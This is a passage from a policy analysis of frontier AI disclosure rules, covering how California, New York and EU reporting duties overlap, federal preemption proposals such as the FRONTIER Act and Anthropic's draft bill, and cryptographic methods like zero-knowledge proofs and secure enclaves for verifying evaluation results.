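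A combined report would have to follow the strictest rule on each point. It would cover harmful manipulation, because the EU rules do, and its public part would have to be ready on release day, because the states allow no delay. The company would also have to update the report every six months for its most capable models. It would still send summaries of internal use to the states separately.

A fuller report also gives a company more ways to break the law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements, so it could arguably cover a false claim in a Model Report sent to Brussels, though California could act only if it learned of the claim.

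### Federal incident reports in place of state ones

California and New York can each let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's. In California, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses this route must tell the office, and breaking the federal standard then also violates California's law.

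The federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports of incidents it now learns about. New York avoided this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a developer using a federal standard must send New York copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sends them to the federal authorities.

Neither state appears to have designated a federal standard as of early December 2026. There is little to designate, because Congress has not passed a frontier AI law and the administration has refused to release information about its voluntary testing framework. A state would struggle to show that an unpublished standard is equivalent to its own. Both clauses also apply only to federal rules on incidents, so an incident report to the EU AI Office would not count, even though it contains far more than California's form covers.

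### What governments may send each other

California may pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state agencies, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records act, but that exemption doesn't bind a federal agency, so someone could request the agency's copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The agency would probably refuse under that act's own exemption for confidential commercial information, which has a different test.

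New York's office may send incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Whether that includes a foreign regulator is unclear.

Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so it might not qualify even if Britain signed such an arrangement. California's Office of Emergency Services might not either, because it is a state regulator, not a national one. Article 78 also does not stop authorities from sharing warnings, so the AI Office could probably alert other governments to an urgent danger without sending them the test results.

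The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter noted that the office will receive unique information about how companies manage risk, and urged it to work closely with other jurisdictions while respecting trade secrets and security. The Commission agreed with Singapore in November 2024 to exchange information and test models together, but a general agreement to cooperate may not provide the guarantees that Article 78 requires.

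The national AI institutes mostly share methods. Nine countries and the EU launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member. For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so there was no secret model to protect. They learned how small differences in method change a score, which helps in comparing results between institutes. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes also published the results of joint tests they had run on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release. Those tests depended on the companies' consent, and the network cannot force a member to share its findings.

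### Public in one country, confidential in another

Governments already differ in what they make public about the same models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published how often DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with malicious requests. Whatever DeepSeek told the Chinese internet regulator about its models' answers remains unpublished. Chinese users can read the American figure, but they can't use it to check the company's filing.

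When a developer publishes a finding online in California, people in Paris can read it too, so it normally stops being a trade secret everywhere. Article 78 restricts what officials may do with confidential information, so it gives them little reason to protect a score that the company has already posted.

Publishing part of the file leaves the rest confidential, however. Suppose a system card reports that a model raised beginners' success rate by 15 percentage points, while the Model Report also describes a second trial with a gain of 23 points. The AI Office would know that the card was misleading but might be unable to say so publicly. It could press the company to correct the card. If an arrangement under Article 78 allowed it, the office could also tell California's Attorney General, who can sue over misleading statements. A notice that a public report doesn't match the private one could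 be a single sentence, and it might be the most useful thing one regulator could send another.

### Proposals in Washington and elsewhere

Congress could make one report sufficient across the United States, or it could override state publication duties and require less. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lawmakers introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The bill's requirements include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

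That version would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that sets a federal minimum standard, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). States can normally require more than a federal minimum, so California could probably keep any publication duty stricter than the federal one.

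Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would also override the three state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the bill for letting evaluators certify themselves and never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. This matters for disclosure because an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only observer inside the company, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

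Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Critics object that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. But the public could learn more than it did from the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, because the government would have to present detailed evidence and court records are normally public. The judge could still seal the most sensitive parts.

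Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard. But he said common federal standards make sense for public disclosure of testing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. He promised to revise the wording to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz said the reply was still unacceptable because the draft was not a very strong standard.

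In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Officials can't sensibly block a training run without evidence about the unfinished model, so under this plan they would learn of dangers well before a public report was due. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also favours a private channel. Under its proposal, developers would file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they had automated their own research, and accredited private verifiers would check their compliance under government supervision.

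The Carnegie Endowment's November report on putting SB 53 into practice, by Ziosi and others, builds on the published documents and proposes ways to make them easier to verify. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the state's approach as an experiment that could provide evidence for federal policy, and that a federal override would cut short. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

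California released its own recommendations eight days later, and they go further. According to the Governor of California, they would have the state set baseline standards for developers and receive reports on more kinds of incidents, and would let it order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. An alert could reach another government or company faster than an annual public report, but each signatory can decide what to send.

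| Proposal | Who would learn more | State publication duties |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie report | California officials and independent evaluators | Remain |
| California's recommendations | Independent verifiers, from training onwards; state officials | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Auditors and the federal government; the public, through model cards | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Probably much the same groups | Probably remain where stricter |
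| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators and the Commerce Department | Overridden |
| Amodei's November plan | Evaluators inside companies and the federal government | Depend on the wording of a bill |
| Paris Call | Other signatories | Unaffected, because it is voluntary |

### Proving a result without revealing the test

Cryptography could let outsiders confirm some results without seeing the questions or the model. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The testers do the same for the questions and scoring rules. After the test, the developer publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that the hashed model got the stated score on the hashed questions. Anyone can check the certificate, and it reveals nothing else. The developer must also fix in advance the random numbers used to generate the answers,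 or it could rerun the test until it got a score it liked.

This has worked on fairly small models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), Tobin South and colleagues proved scores for models whose weights stayed private. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun and colleagues, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes per answer, proving all 2,000 answers in the imagined virology test (200 questions, ten attempts each) would take 500 hours, or about three weeks. Many machines could share the work, but a frontier model is probably far larger and may write much longer answers.

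This method hides the questions from the public but not from the developer, who needs them to produce the proof. A secure enclave can hide them from the developer too. It is a protected area of a chip that runs an agreed program, keeps its data hidden from the computer's owner, and signs a statement of what it ran. The testers load their questions, the developer loads its model, and only the score comes out. OpenMined, a non-profit, tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 and public biology questions as stand-ins. *Attestable Audits* (Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar prototype built for Llama 3.1.

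Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but users have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer would have if the test ran in its own data centre.

Neither technique shows that a test was sound. If the search tool had silently failed during the virology test, the proof would still be valid, but the score would be misleadingly low. A regulator that can rerun the test has a better chance of noticing the failure. The EU Code suggests that a company can show its results are reproducible by, for example, securely giving the AI Office enough test data, code and documentation.

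A trial with human volunteers is even harder to verify this way. A proof could confirm what the model wrote to each of the 200 beginners who used it, but someone would still have to visit the laboratory to check how many succeeded.
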